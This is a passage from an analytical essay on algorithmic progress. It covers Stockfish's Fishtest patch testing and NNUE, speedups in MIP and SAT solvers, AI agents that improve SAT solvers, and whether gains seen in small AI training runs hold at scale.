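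Elo differences add up, whereas compute-equivalent gains multiply, so a share of the total Elo gain is roughly comparable to a log share. Giving an engine more time to think shows how much Elo extra compute is worth. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the developers' measurements, includes a test in which an engine with eight times as long to think was 218 Elo stronger. For small speedups, the developers estimate that 1 percent is worth about 1.4 Elo in games of about a minute per side. A 1.2x gain, which Amodei calls small, is worth very roughly 25 to 40 Elo, while a typical Stockfish patch is worth about 1 Elo or less.

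### One patch from test to merge

Stockfish's developers test patches on Fishtest, a volunteer computing network. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Gary Linscott wrote it and modelled it on SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to analyse radio signals. A volunteer's computer downloads the current Stockfish and the patched version, compiles both, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results. The server queues the tests and stops each one once its result is statistically clear.

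*Creating my first test*, Stockfish's guide for contributors, says each test should contain one idea. A patch first plays short games, in which each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. If it passes, it plays longer games with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. The contributor can then ask the maintainers to merge it, though they may refuse a patch that adds a lot of complexity for little benefit.

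One patch from May 2025 made a penalty in the engine's calculations depend on how far ahead it was looking. *Stockfish* (2025), a forum thread that reposts accepted changes, gives its results:

| | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 31,648 | 177,720 |
| Wins | 8,358 | 45,524 |
| Losses | 8,050 | 44,920 |
| Draws | 15,240 | 87,276 |
| Estimated gain | 3.4 Elo | 1.2 Elo |

The patch passed the long test with only 604 more wins than losses. At three minutes a game, that test would take about a year on one processor core.

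The short test probably overstated the gain. A test ends as soon as the results look good enough, which tends to happen during a lucky run. The patch may also help less when the engine has more time per move.

Contributors can also propose simplifications, which only have to avoid making the engine noticeably weaker. Testing them can take just as much computation. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1036* (2025) records a simplification that needed 187,776 short games and 159,378 long ones to pass.

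### The sequential test

Fishtest decides when to stop with a sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses, that the patch is worth a points and that it is worth b points, by calculating the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln [P(results if the gain is b) / P(results if the gain is a)]

The patch passes when the LLR reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and fails when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the chance of accepting a patch worth only a, and β is the chance of rejecting one worth b. Fishtest sets both to 5 percent, so the limits are ±ln 19, or ±2.94.

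The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Stockfish's bounds as 0 and 2 for the short test, 0.5 and 2.5 for the long test, and −1.75 and 0.25 for simplifications. The bounds are in normalised Elo, which divides the advantage in score by the random variation in results. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that this makes the expected length of a test independent of how many games end in draws. In the long test above, 1.18 ordinary Elo came to about 2.5 normalised Elo.

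For small gains, a good approximation is

LLR ≈ N(b − a)(x − (a + b)/2) / 347²

where N is the number of games, x is the measured gain in normalised Elo, and 347 is a conversion constant. For the long test above, this gives 177,720 × 2 × (2.5 − 1.5) / 347² ≈ 2.95, which matches the reported value and is just over the limit.

Treating the LLR as a random walk, as Fishtest's own estimates do, also gives a patch's chance of passing and the average number of games a test takes. The figures below assume that a patch is worth the same amount in both tests and that results vary as much as they did for the May 2025 patch.

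| True gain | Chance of passing both tests | Average games in short test | Average games in long test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% | 160,000 | 116,000 |
| 0.5 Elo | about 10% | 260,000 | 230,000 |
| 1 Elo | about 80% | 160,000 | 210,000 |
| 2 Elo | over 99% | 60,000 | 65,000 |

A 1 Elo gain takes about 370,000 games to confirm, and a 2 Elo gain about 125,000. If the number of games were fixed in advance instead of determined by a sequential test, halving the gain would quadruple the number of games needed.

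Rejecting a useless patch also takes many games, about 160,000 short ones on average. The test also rejects about nine in ten patches that would improve the engine by half an Elo point. To recover some of these, developers may combine two trivial patches that narrowly failed and test them together. They can also tune many numerical settings at once. The tuning program plays pairs of games between versions with the settings shifted in opposite directions, then moves the settings slightly towards the winner's.

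Testing also takes more games as an engine improves. The wiki suggests bounds of 0 and 10 for engines outside the top 200. The bounds in Stockfish's short test are about a fifth as far apart, and the number of games needed rises with the inverse square of that distance, so the test takes about 25 times as many games.

### The yield from small patches

For version 15, released in April 2022, Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept 200, or about 1.5 percent. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion test games in the preceding year, or about five million for each change kept. By autumn 2026, Fishtest, the project's testing system, had used about 20,900 years of processor time on more than 10 billion games, or about a minute per game. At that rate, each change kept for version 15 took about ten years of processor time to find.

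Version 15 was 36 Elo stronger than version 14, or about 0.2 Elo per change. *Useful data* reports gains of 42 to 74 Elo in very fast games, depending on the openings, which raises the average to at most 0.4 Elo per change. The average change was therefore equivalent to a speedup of about 0.1 to 0.3 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for an average late record in the nanoGPT speedrun.

This average is lower than the 1 Elo or so that a patch needs to pass reliably. Simplifications bring it down, since they aren't meant to make the engine stronger. The tests also tend to overstate the gains of patches that pass, and some gains probably overlap.

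Even within the hand-written code, some techniques added much more strength than others. In 2018, Joost VandeVondele switched off one search technique at a time and played 60,000 games without each. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018) records that removing razoring, which stops searching unpromising positions early, lowered the engine's rating by about 2 Elo. Removing singular extensions, which search deeper when one move seems much better than the rest, lowered it by about 60.

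Progress from small patches was uneven over short periods. In the 2020 forum thread *this will be the merge of a lifetime*, a contributor described an "elo drought" after version 11, then very fast progress, then several slow weeks.

### AlphaZero, Leela and NNUE

In December 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of about 100 Elo. AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so better methods may not explain the whole lead. Linscott, who had written Fishtest, then led Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on AlphaZero's approach. Leela beat Stockfish in two finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship.

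Small patches apparently made up much of this gap. Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, still used its hand-written formula, and its developers rated it 150 Elo above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. But gains against older versions of the same engine may not carry over fully to a different kind of opponent, and one of Leela's two wins in the finals came in 2020.

The larger change to Stockfish came later that year, when it adopted NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" that evaluates positions. An engine searches through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. Experts had written Stockfish's earlier evaluation formula from chess concepts and tuned it on Fishtest. NNUE instead learned from millions of positions already scored by a moderately deep search.

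Yu Nasu invented NNUE in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It runs quickly on an ordinary processor because each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. When the developers disabled this shortcut in a later version, the engine ran 46 percent slower and lost about 68 Elo.

According to Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation*, the network beat the old formula by about 93 Elo in 60,000 short games when the developers merged it in August 2020. Stockfish 12, released the following month, also included related tuning of the rest of the engine. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers estimates its lead over version 11 at about 130 Elo, while *Useful data* gives estimates of 174 to 217 Elo in very fast games.

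NNUE came from shogi, not from the seven years of patches to the hand-written formula. Adapting it took relatively little computation. *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived wiki page, says that one or a few people could train some of the strong networks within days. The developers then used Fishtest to confirm the gain and tune the engine around it. Many of the useful ideas in the speedrun also came from outside the contest.

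### How much of the gain came from NNUE

Adding up the available measurements gives a rough total since 2013. Stockfish gained about 120 Elo in Fishtest's first year. According to its release notes, version 6 was about 50 Elo stronger than version 5, and version 7 was about 60 stronger than version 6. *Useful data* covers versions 7 to 15 with three sets of openings. After that, the release notes give gains of up to 50 Elo for version 16, 46 for version 17, 46 for version 18 and 44 for version 19, released in September 2026.

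| Period | Elo gain |
|---|---|
| First year of Fishtest | about 120 |
| Versions 5 to 7 | about 110 |
| Versions 7 to 11 | 207–242 |
| Versions 11 to 12, including NNUE | 174–217 |
| Versions 12 to 15 | 174–222 |
| Versions 15 to 19 | up to 186 |
| Total | about 970–1,080 |

The step from version 11 to version 12 makes up 17 to 20 percent of the total. Counting only the 93 Elo measured at the merge lowers NNUE's share to about 9 percent, while crediting it with everything since version 11 raises its share to about 55 percent. Each of these is defensible. (They are also rough, since the rows come from tests with different openings and time controls.)

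The high figure includes gains from many later patches that shouorld not all be attributed to NNUE, since some were unrelated to evaluation. But the low figure leaves out improvements to the network itself, which were impossible before 2020. Stockfish's developers attributed version 14's better evaluation to two major steps in designing and training the network, one of them a collaboration with the Leela team.

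Stockfish's developers trained version 18's networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. This is a form of distillation, so some of the benefit of AlphaZero's approach reached Stockfish through better data. The Elo totals don't account for the computation that went into Leela.

The credit each change gets also depends on the order of the changes. NNUE replaced a formula that years of patches had already improved. If it had replaced the 2013 formula, its gain would probably have been larger, and the later patches to the formula would have got no credit. The developers deleted the formula completely in 2023, much as Enos's refiners stopped improving a process once a new one displaced it.

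### Elo compression and thinking time

Very strong engines draw most of their games against each other, so the same improvement in play produces a smaller Elo gain. This effect, called Elo compression, is weaker when games start from unbalanced openings, which produce more wins and losses. With a minute per side, Stockfish 17 was 164 Elo ahead of Stockfish 14 from unbalanced openings, but only 72 ahead from more balanced ones.

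Compression makes recent gains look small beside earlier ones. One way to correct for this is to divide each version's gain by the Elo that a 20 percent advantage in thinking time added at that point. Depending on the openings, that advantage added 33 to 38 Elo for version 7 and about 25 for version 15. The correction slightly lowers version 12's share of the total gain from version 7 to version 15, from 28–33 percent to 25–31 percent.

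Rating differences between Stockfish versions are smaller in longer games, but the share of the gain that came with version 12 is about the same. In ratings by the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained 470 Elo between versions 9 and 18 at the shortest time control and 268 at the longest. The step to version 12 accounted for 36 percent of the gain at the shortest time control and 34 percent at the longest. These shares are higher than the 17 to 20 percent mainly because the period starts in 2018, after many of the small gains had been made.

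Progress is clearer when measured by how much longer an old engine must search to match a new one. Version 14 needs about 6 times as long as version 17 in ten-second games and about 16 times as long in one-minute games, though the 16x figure is an extrapolation, since the largest handicap in the published results was 8x. This compute-equivalent gain depends on scale, even though no change as large as the arrival of NNUE separates the two versions.

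This may be because newer versions ignore more unpromising moves at each step, and the savings compound as the engine looks further ahead. To search 30 steps ahead from the starting position, Stockfish 10 examines 21 times as many positions as Stockfish 17. At 49 steps, it examines 338 times as many. A deeper search doesn't always make an engine stronger, since the engine can miss good moves by ignoring too much. Still, many small patches can together produce a scale-dependent gain, so finding such a gain in language models doesn't prove that a single large innovation caused it.

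### Software and hardware

The same 20 percent comparisons give a rough estimate of software's contribution. From version 7 in 2016 to version 15 in 2022, Stockfish improved by as much as it would have from running on a processor about 24 to 30 times as fast. If processors had doubled in speed every two years, they would have become about nine times as fast over the same period. Software would then account for about 60 percent of the combined gain on a log scale.

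This probably understates software's contribution. The method extrapolates from small differences in time, and extra time helps less as the difference grows. For versions 14 and 17, it predicts that the older engine needs less than 3 times as long to match the newer one in ten-second games, but direct tests found that it needs 6 times as long.

The contributions of hardware and software are hard to separate, however. Running old and new versions on a modern processor credits software with gains that may depend on the processor's newer features. Version 18, for example, includes code written for modern processor instructions. Hardware also helped the developers find the software improvements, through the years of processor time that volunteers supplied.

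### Conditions that made patch testing work

Stockfish's developers wanted the engine to win more chess games, and they could test each patch by playing short games, which took little compute. Short games were an imperfect guide, so they checked promising patches in longer ones. Small tests of language models also take little compute, but they are less directly relevant to the goal. In the speedrun, a 0.7 percent speedup is roughly equivalent to 1 Elo in one-minute games, and it lowers the loss by about as much as the loss varies between runs. If the baseline were already well measured, about eleven runs, taking about two hours in total on one H100 chip, would be enough to detect that speedup with Fishtest's error rates.

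So gains this small are not necessarily too expensive to detect in a small language model. But companies want better large models, and no company could afford to repeat a frontier training run eleven times to check a 0.7 percent gain. Fishtest's long games use only about six times as much thinking time as its short ones, while a frontier run uses many millions of times more computation than a speedrun.

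A shared codebase also helped. Contributors test each patch against the latest version, which measures what the patch adds to everything already accepted. An AI company can do the same internally, but companies don't share their best recipes. If a company instead tests many changes separately against one old baseline, their gains may overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

Stockfish's patches added up to steady gains between releases, partly because time controls stayed much the same. AI training runs, however, keep growing, so a company may have to retest changes it has already accepted. This growth would matter less if most gains were equally large at every scale of training.

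Games are also independent of one another, so Fishtest can divide a test among tens of thousands of processor cores. With 10,000 cores, the May 2025 patch's long test, which used a year of processor time, would take about an hour. Small training experiments can likewise run on separate machines, but a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips.

Fishtest's capacity is still limited. The guide asks contributors not to run too many tests at once, because this slows the system down. More contributors would produce more ideas to test, but without more processors, each idea would wait longer.

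## How speedups in mixed-integer programming and SAT solvers break down

Like chess engines, optimisation solvers search through huge numbers of possibilities, and researchers can still run many old versions on modern computers. Progress is especially well documented for two kinds of solver. Mixed-integer programming (MIP) solvers find the best plan within a set of limits, such as where to site factories or which coal mines to close. SAT (satisfiability) solvers work out whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once, which helps engineers find faults in hardware and software. In both, a few components matter much more than the others. The size of the total gain is less certain because it depends heavily on which problems researchers choose and how they count those that old solvers couldn't finish.

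### How the solvers work

In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose a lorry can carry 10 tonnes. Crate A weighs 6 tonnes and earns £900, while crates B and C each weigh 5 tonnes and earn £700. The solver first allows fractions of crates, turning the problem into a linear program, which is much easier to solve. The best fractional plan takes all of A and four-fifths of B, for £1,460. No load of whole crates can earn more than that, but dropping the fraction of B leaves only A.

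The solver can then branch, or split the problem into one case with B and one without. It solves the fractional version of each case and splits again where necessary. It drops any case that can't beat the best real plan found so far.

The solver can also add cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional plans without ruling out any whole-number ones. A and B together weigh 11 tonnes, so a load can include at most one of them, and the same is true of A and C. With these two constraints, the best plan is B and C, for £1,400, even when fractions are allowed, so the solver finishes without branching. Branch-and-cut combines branching with cutting planes. Modern solvers also use presolve, which simplifies the problem before the search begins, and heuristics, which look for good plans early so that the solver can drop more cases.

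A SAT problem is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. Suppose Carol will come to dinner only if Dan and Eve both come, but Dan and Eve refuse to come together. The clauses are "not Carol, or Dan", "not Carol, or Eve" and "not Dan, or not Eve". A solver that tries inviting Carol has to add Dan and Eve, which breaks the third clause.

An older method called DPLL would back up and try leaving Carol out. But if it had already made 20 unrelated choices, it might reach the same contradiction for every combination of them, up to about a million times. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) finds which choices caused the contradiction and adds a clause that rules them out, in this case "not Carol". It then jumps back past the unrelated choices and never tries including Carol again.

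### Twelve versions of CPLEX

Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, compared twelve versions of CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, from 1991 to 2007. He ran each version on 1,892 real-world problems, using identical computers and a limit of 30,000 seconds per run. For each pair of consecutive versions, he took the problems that at least one of them solved and averaged the ratios of their solution times. Multiplying these averages gave a total speedup of more than 29,000x, or about 1.9x a year.

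| Version | Speedup over the previous version | Log share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | about 3.1x | 11% |
| 3.0 | nearly 5.5x | 17% |
| 6.5 | more than 10x | 22% |
| The other eight combined | about 170x | 50% |

Bixby attributes the jump at version 3.0 to a mature form of the dual simplex method, a way of solving linear programs. The larger jump, in 1998, came from a backlog of published theory. Mathematicians had worked on integer programming since the mid-1960s, and some had shown that cutting planes and presolve could solve real problems that seemed intractable, but commercial solvers still used much the same MIP methods as in the 1970s. Gurobi, which now sells a rival solver, credits Ed Rothberg and Zonghao Gu with searching this literature and implementing a huge number of its ideas in version 6.5.

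Version 6.5 therefore looks like one very large gain in the release history, though it combined many ideas. One was the use of general-purpose cutting planes, including those Ralph Gomory invented, which practitioners had long dismissed until Egon Balas and his colleagues showed that they worked well. Developers made rapid progress by importing ideas that others had spent years developing, as in the early months of the nanoGPT speedrun.

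The 29,000x total depends on how Bixby combined his results. Andrea Lodi compared the first and last versions directly and found an average speedup of only 67.9x, according to *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold et al., 2022). He used the same time limit as Bixby and a similar number of problems. The old version solved 15 percent of them in time, and the new one solved 67 percent.

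The time limit explains much of the difference. Suppose a problem takes the old version a year and the new one 30 seconds. The real speedup is about a million, but a direct test with a 30,000-second limit records only 1,000x. Comparing consecutive versions reduces this error because they can solve many of the same problems. But each comparison uses a different set of problems, which presumably became harder as the solvers improved. Lodi's figure is too low, and Bixby's doesn't describe the average speedup on any fixed set of problems. Some chained totals are even larger, such as the 780,000x for 1991 to 2015 quoted in *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015).

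Hernandez and Brown note in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which measures the progress of image classifiers, that Bixby also had a commercial interest in showing rapid progress, since he ran Gurobi when he published these results. They add that progress in this field looks smooth partly because it is averaged over many problems of varying difficulty.

### Bursts and plateaus in linear programming

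MIP solvers solve many linear programs during a search, so they benefit whenever linear programming gets faster. By the 1980s, practitioners believed that the simplex method, the standard algorithm since 1947, had little room for improvement. In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar published a rival method that had better theoretical guarantees and could also work in practice.

According to Bixby, Karmarkar's paper revived interest in all of linear programming, including the simplex method. On fixed hardware, CPLEX's linear solver became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, using the fastest available algorithm for each problem. Bixby reported essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms from 2004 to 2012, and Gurobi (2017) still described little progress since 2004.

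In oil refining, too, a new process led to a series of improvements that eventually ended. Karmarkar's share of the 3,300x speedup is hard to determine, because his method helped partly by encouraging people to improve its competitor. But the plateau after 2004 is a reason not to assume that small gains will always be available. Developers still had a commercial reason to look for them, since Bixby estimates that slow linear programming prevented about 2 percent of real MIP problems from being solved.

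### Removing one component at a time

Bixby and Rothberg (2007) disabled individual components of a solver to measure how much each mattered. Without presolve at the start of the search, the solver was about ten times slower on average. Removing cutting planes slowed it even more, but removing any other component tested, including heuristics and branching rules, slowed it less. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single technique explains the progress of modern solvers. That seems right, although some techniques contribute much more than others.

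Removing one component at a time doesn't give each component's exact share of a speedup, because components can overlap or depend on each other. Suppose two kinds of cutting plane each make a solver four times faster, but using both is no better than using one. Removing either from a solver that has both has no effect, so each appears worthless. Suppose instead that two presolve steps do nothing separately but give a 4x speedup together, because one removes variables that block the other. Removing either makes the solver four times slower, so multiplying the two results gives 16x, although the real gain is 4x.

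Koch and colleagues report both kinds of interaction in MIP solvers. Gundlach and colleagues found mostly overlap when they combined changes to language models. Outsiders studying commercial solvers also don't know exactly which features each company added.

### Larger gains on harder problems

The speedup from a better solver usually depends on how hard the problem is. These earlier comparisons of CPLEX versions, summarised by Koch and colleagues, hold the hardware fixed:

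| Comparison | All problems | Problems that were hard for the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, 1997 to 2001 | 2.3x | over 20x for more than 500,000 constraints |
| MIP, 1997 to 2002 | about 12x | 528x for those that took over 27 hours |
| MIP, 2002 to 2012 | 4.7x | up to 79x |

The last row comes from *Mixed Integer Programming* (Achterberg and Wunderling, 2013), which used 2,928 MIP problems. According to Koch and colleagues, even these figures are too low, because the old version timed out on 732 problems and the new one on only 87.

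A new solver's speedup is larger on harder problems if its search grows more slowly with each added choice. Suppose each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the old solver's search but multiplies the new solver's by only 1.5. If the old search takes T steps, the new one takes about T^0.585, which reduces the number of steps by a factor of T^0.415. That factor is about 18 when T is a thousand and 310 when T is a million. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM follows the same kind of power law, with training computation in place of T.

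The table probably exaggerates this effect, however. Reordering a problem's constraints can greatly change a MIP solver's running time, so some problems were classed as hard because the old version happened to run slowly on them. A new version would do better on those even if it were no faster overall. To avoid this bias, researchers could run several reordered copies of each problem, using some to classify its difficulty and others to measure the speedup.

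Harder problems also don't always bring larger gains. Koch and colleagues chose nine examples to compare solvers and computers from around 2001 with those from around 2020, and the combined speedup from software and hardware ranged from 33x to 43,725x. The largest speedup came on a problem where the old solver explored 28,354 cases and the new one explored only one. But on a problem where the old solver explored 467,454 cases, the new one still explored 192,719, and the combined speedup was only 57x.

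### From unsolvable to solvable

Koch and colleagues also compared solvers from about 2001 and 2020 more broadly. For each problem, they used the fastest available solver from each period and ran both on the same computer. They estimated the hardware improvement separately by running old code on a Pentium III and on a modern processor.

| | Better algorithms | Better hardware | Combined | Algorithms' log share |
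|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 9x | 20x | 180x | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 50x | 20x | 1,000x | 57% |

The 50x is an average over the 105 of 339 MIP problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day, so it leaves out the most striking progress. In the newest of the three problem collections, 149 of the 240 problems could not be solved by any of the old solvers within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on them.

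Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives about 830x, but Koch and colleagues reject this as a measure of the speedup because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken. The result depends mainly on the time limit the researcher sets. Counting each failure as taking exactly the time limit would give a speedup on this collection of 37x with a one-hour limit and 335x with a 24-hour limit. Penalising failures more heavily could raise it to 8,125x.

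They describe a typical life cycle in which better algorithms first make a problem solvable, then algorithms and hardware both make it faster to solve, and once it is easy, almost all further speedup comes from hardware. Speedups measured on easy problems therefore understate how much algorithms contribute. However, developers have tuned the new solvers on these same public collections, which biases the measurements in favor of algorithms.

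Improvements in hardware and algorithms now complement each other less than they used to. Most new processors gain power by adding cores, which let a solver examine more cases at once, but most recent MIP techniques reduce the number of cases to examine. The old solvers solved two of the 339 problems without any branching, and the new ones solved 25.

### The main components of a SAT solver

Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011), in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, disabled the main features of MiniSAT, a widely used solver, one at a time. They tested clause learning and three other features:

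- a branching rule that favours variables involved in recent contradictions
- watched literals, a shortcut that lets the solver monitor only two conditions in each clause
- restarts, in which the solver periodically abandons its current choices and begins again

They ran ten shuffled copies of each of 1,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Version of MiniSAT | Runs solved out of 10,000 | Loss |
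|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9,068 | |
| Without restarts | 8,653 | 415 |
| Without watched literals | 8,409 | 659 |
| With an older branching rule | 6,932 | 2,136 |
| Without clause learning | 4,837 | 4,231 |

Minor settings mattered much less. The solver lost fewer than 200 runs when changes were made to how thoroughly it shortened its learned clauses or how it timed its restarts. Choosing every branch at random lost 1,743 runs, which was surprisingly still better than using the older rule.

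The results behind these averages differ widely between kinds of problem. Without clause learning, MiniSAT succeeded in 965 of 1,000 runs on circuit-testing problems, but in none of the 100 runs on problems about configuring computer networks. On cryptography problems, the branching rule mattered even more than clause learning. On problems from a branch of software theory, the solver did slightly better without restarts.

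The features also depend on each other. The branching rule uses the same contradictions as clause learning, so Katebi and colleagues kept the analysis of contradictions and discarded only the resulting clauses. Their version without clause learning therefore still did most of the computation for learning but got only part of the benefit.

All four main features date from 1996 to 2001. Sakallah and Marques-Silva have both since argued that SAT solving has had no major breakthrough for nearly two decades. In *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues tested this claim by running competition winners from 1992 to 2022 on the same computers. Recent solvers did better on all six collections of problems, including one from 2002. Most years brought little improvement, but performance jumped every three to five years. One jump came in the mid-2000s, when developers began simplifying problems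 before the search, and another came from a combination of techniques introduced after 2016.

Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they have an interest in the result because they develop solvers and organise competitions. Developers also tune each new solver on problems from earlier competitions, so some of the gains may be too specialised to help elsewhere. In a study of MaxSAT, a related task in which the solver satisfies as many clauses as it can, competition winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better than MiniSAT on most groups of problems.

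### Old solvers on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared software and hardware by running solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer. They also tested a set of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented old and new methods in the same programming style. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems.

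| Solvers | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| Three old solvers, combined | 87 | 124 |
| Three new solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Three new solvers, combined | 124 | 198 |
| Knuth's, without clause learning | 6 | 4 |
| The same, with preprocessing | 4 | 45 |
| Knuth's, with clause learning | 31 | 98 |
| The same, with preprocessing | 31 | 104 |

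New software on the old computer did better on average than old software on the new one, but the combined results were exactly equal. Starting from 87 problems, new hardware alone added 37 and new software alone also added 37. Together they added 111, so a third of the improvement required both. Whichever change comes second gets credit for 74 problems instead of 37. (This pattern could appear even if the speedups multiplied exactly, because the number of problems solved isn't proportional to the logarithm of speed.)

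Some of the interaction comes from tuning software for current hardware. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had adapted it too closely to modern processors.

Knuth's solvers allow a cleaner comparison of methods. Without preprocessing, adding clause learning solved 25 more problems on the old computer and 94 more on the new one, so its benefit grew with available computation. With preprocessing, the benefit grew only from 27 to 59. On the new computer, adding preprocessing solved 41 more problems without clause learning but only 6 more with it. The two techniques evidently overlap, and each looks much more important when the other is missing.

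### Planned and retrospective comparisons

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined solvers alongside chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations and machine learning. Grace found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware, and that algorithms improved mostly in small steps, with fairly smooth progress on the scale of years.

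By her figures, performance in SAT competitions improved by 5 to 15 percent a year, while some MIP solvers roughly doubled in speed each year. Over sixteen years, those rates compound to between 2x and 9x for SAT and about 65,000x for MIP.

Grace cautions that the comparison between MIP and SAT may be misleading because MIP attracted attention for having improved so quickly, while the SAT competitions measured progress from one contest to the next. Retrospective studies of SAT also show faster progress than the competitions do. The timing may have mattered too, since her competition data cover only 2007 to 2011, between the two main jumps in Biere and colleagues' results.

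The same selection problem affects claims about algorithms in general. In 2010, scientific advisers to the US president wrote that algorithms had improved far more than processors in many areas. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Thompson (2021) points out that the advisers relied on data from linear solvers, which may not be typical.

### SAT solvers rewritten by AI agents

AI agents can now improve SAT solvers without a person writing the code. *AutoSAT* (2024) asked language models for a complete solver, but they produced programs of fewer than 1,000 tokens, too short to compete with even a simple existing solver of over 5,000. Changing existing solvers worked better. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) used a language model to modify parts of solvers and improved the score of Z3, a popular program, by 11 percent.

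*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that uses AI models to improve SAT solvers. It started with five strong solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes, another edited the code, and 800 machines tested the result on 400 problems from that competition. On the 2025 competition's problems, which the system had not seen, three of the best versions solved 344 to 347, while the human-designed winner solved 334 on the same computers.

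Most of the improvement came in the first five to ten cycles, when the agents made obvious changes such as combining the strengths of the five original solvers. Later they added smaller optimisations, with diminishing returns, and overtook the 2025 winner on the 2024 problems at around cycle 50. This is good evidence that agents can recombine human ideas and add small gains, but much weaker evidence that they can invent something as important as clause learning, which all leading solvers already use.

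People also supplied the automatic checks that rejected bad changes. These caught 11 versions that crashed, 4 that gave invalid results and 9 that were significantly slower. Agents that started without human-written rules did consistently worse. But the tests took little computing. With the competition's limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, testing one solver on 400 problems takes at most 23 days of processor time, or under an hour and a half on 800 machines. Seventy such tests would take less than five processor-years, compared with the 20,900 that volunteers have given Stockfish.

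### Differences from AI training

SATLUTION's tests were useful partly because the agents could try each change on full-sized problems, with the same time limit as the competition. A solver developer can check whether an idea's benefit grows with scale by running harder problems. An AI company tests most changes on small models, so it may have to extrapolate from a line fitted to those results.

Solvers also don't learn from a large collection of text, so their history can't show how much of AI progress came from better data. Developers do tune solvers on old problems, but that is more like adjusting a training recipe to suit a benchmark than improving the training data.

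The gains that grow with problem difficulty are a better match for language models. A harder problem for a solver corresponds roughly to a lower target loss for a language model, since both require more computation with the old method. Similarly, a solver that makes a problem practical for the first time is like a model recipe that makes a large training run possible. But the gains grow for different reasons. A solver's search can grow exponentially with problem size, whereas nobody has an equally clear explanation of why a transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's.

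Koch and colleagues also observe that each new idea in MIP now helps a smaller fraction of problems. Expert datasets for particular skills may have the same limitation in AI.

Faster hardware also helped developers find better software, as it did for Stockfish. Bixby writes that faster computers in the 1970s let developers try methods that would have been unworkable on earlier machines. Ho and colleagues, who cite his work as a precedent for theirs, also note that more computing power let developers implement more advanced algorithms. A developer with 1960s hardware could have read the same theory but couldn't practically have tested which parts of it worked on large problems.

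## Whether gains found in small experiments hold in large training runs

AI companies test most ideas on small models and infer from the results how the ideas would perform in a large training run. People who argue about whether this works often treat three questions as one: whether a gain is the same size at every scale, whether it appears in small runs at all, and whether researchers can predict its size in a large run from a series of small ones.

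A small experiment can undervalue a method whose advantage grows with compute. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the old one at 10^17 FLOP, but its compute-equivalent gain grows as C^0.28, where C is training compute, the rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues' exponents for the transformer and the LSTM. The gain would be 0.5x at 10^17 FLOP, 0.95x at 10^18 and 1.8x at 10^19. A researcher who ran only the smallest test would drop the method, but the three results together form a straight line on logarithmic axes, and extending it to 10^25 FLOP would give a gain of 87x. If the slope were wrong by 0.05, that forecast would be off by a factor of two, which is small compared with the gain.

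### Advances that depend on computation

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used published results to sort well-known advances into two groups. "Compute-independent" advances give roughly the same gain at any scale, while "compute-dependent" ones help little or even do harm in small runs but help a lot in large ones. They put the transformer (20x to 50x), mixture-of-experts models (7x to 11x) and sparse attention (4.8x to 7x), in which each token uses information from only some of the earlier ones, in the compute-dependent group. The compute-independent group includes rotary position encoding (1.7x) and layer normalisation (1.67x).

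Henry Josephson, one of the team, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He wrote that the largest advances had needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances made up perhaps 99 percent of the total gain. Multiplying the team's estimates together and taking logarithms gives these advances a share of 86 to 89 percent.

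The team also trained small versions of GPT-2. Josephson describes a model with 165 million parameters, but the current version of the paper reports two, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps.

| Change | Gain, 50M model | Gain, 110M model |
|---|---|---|
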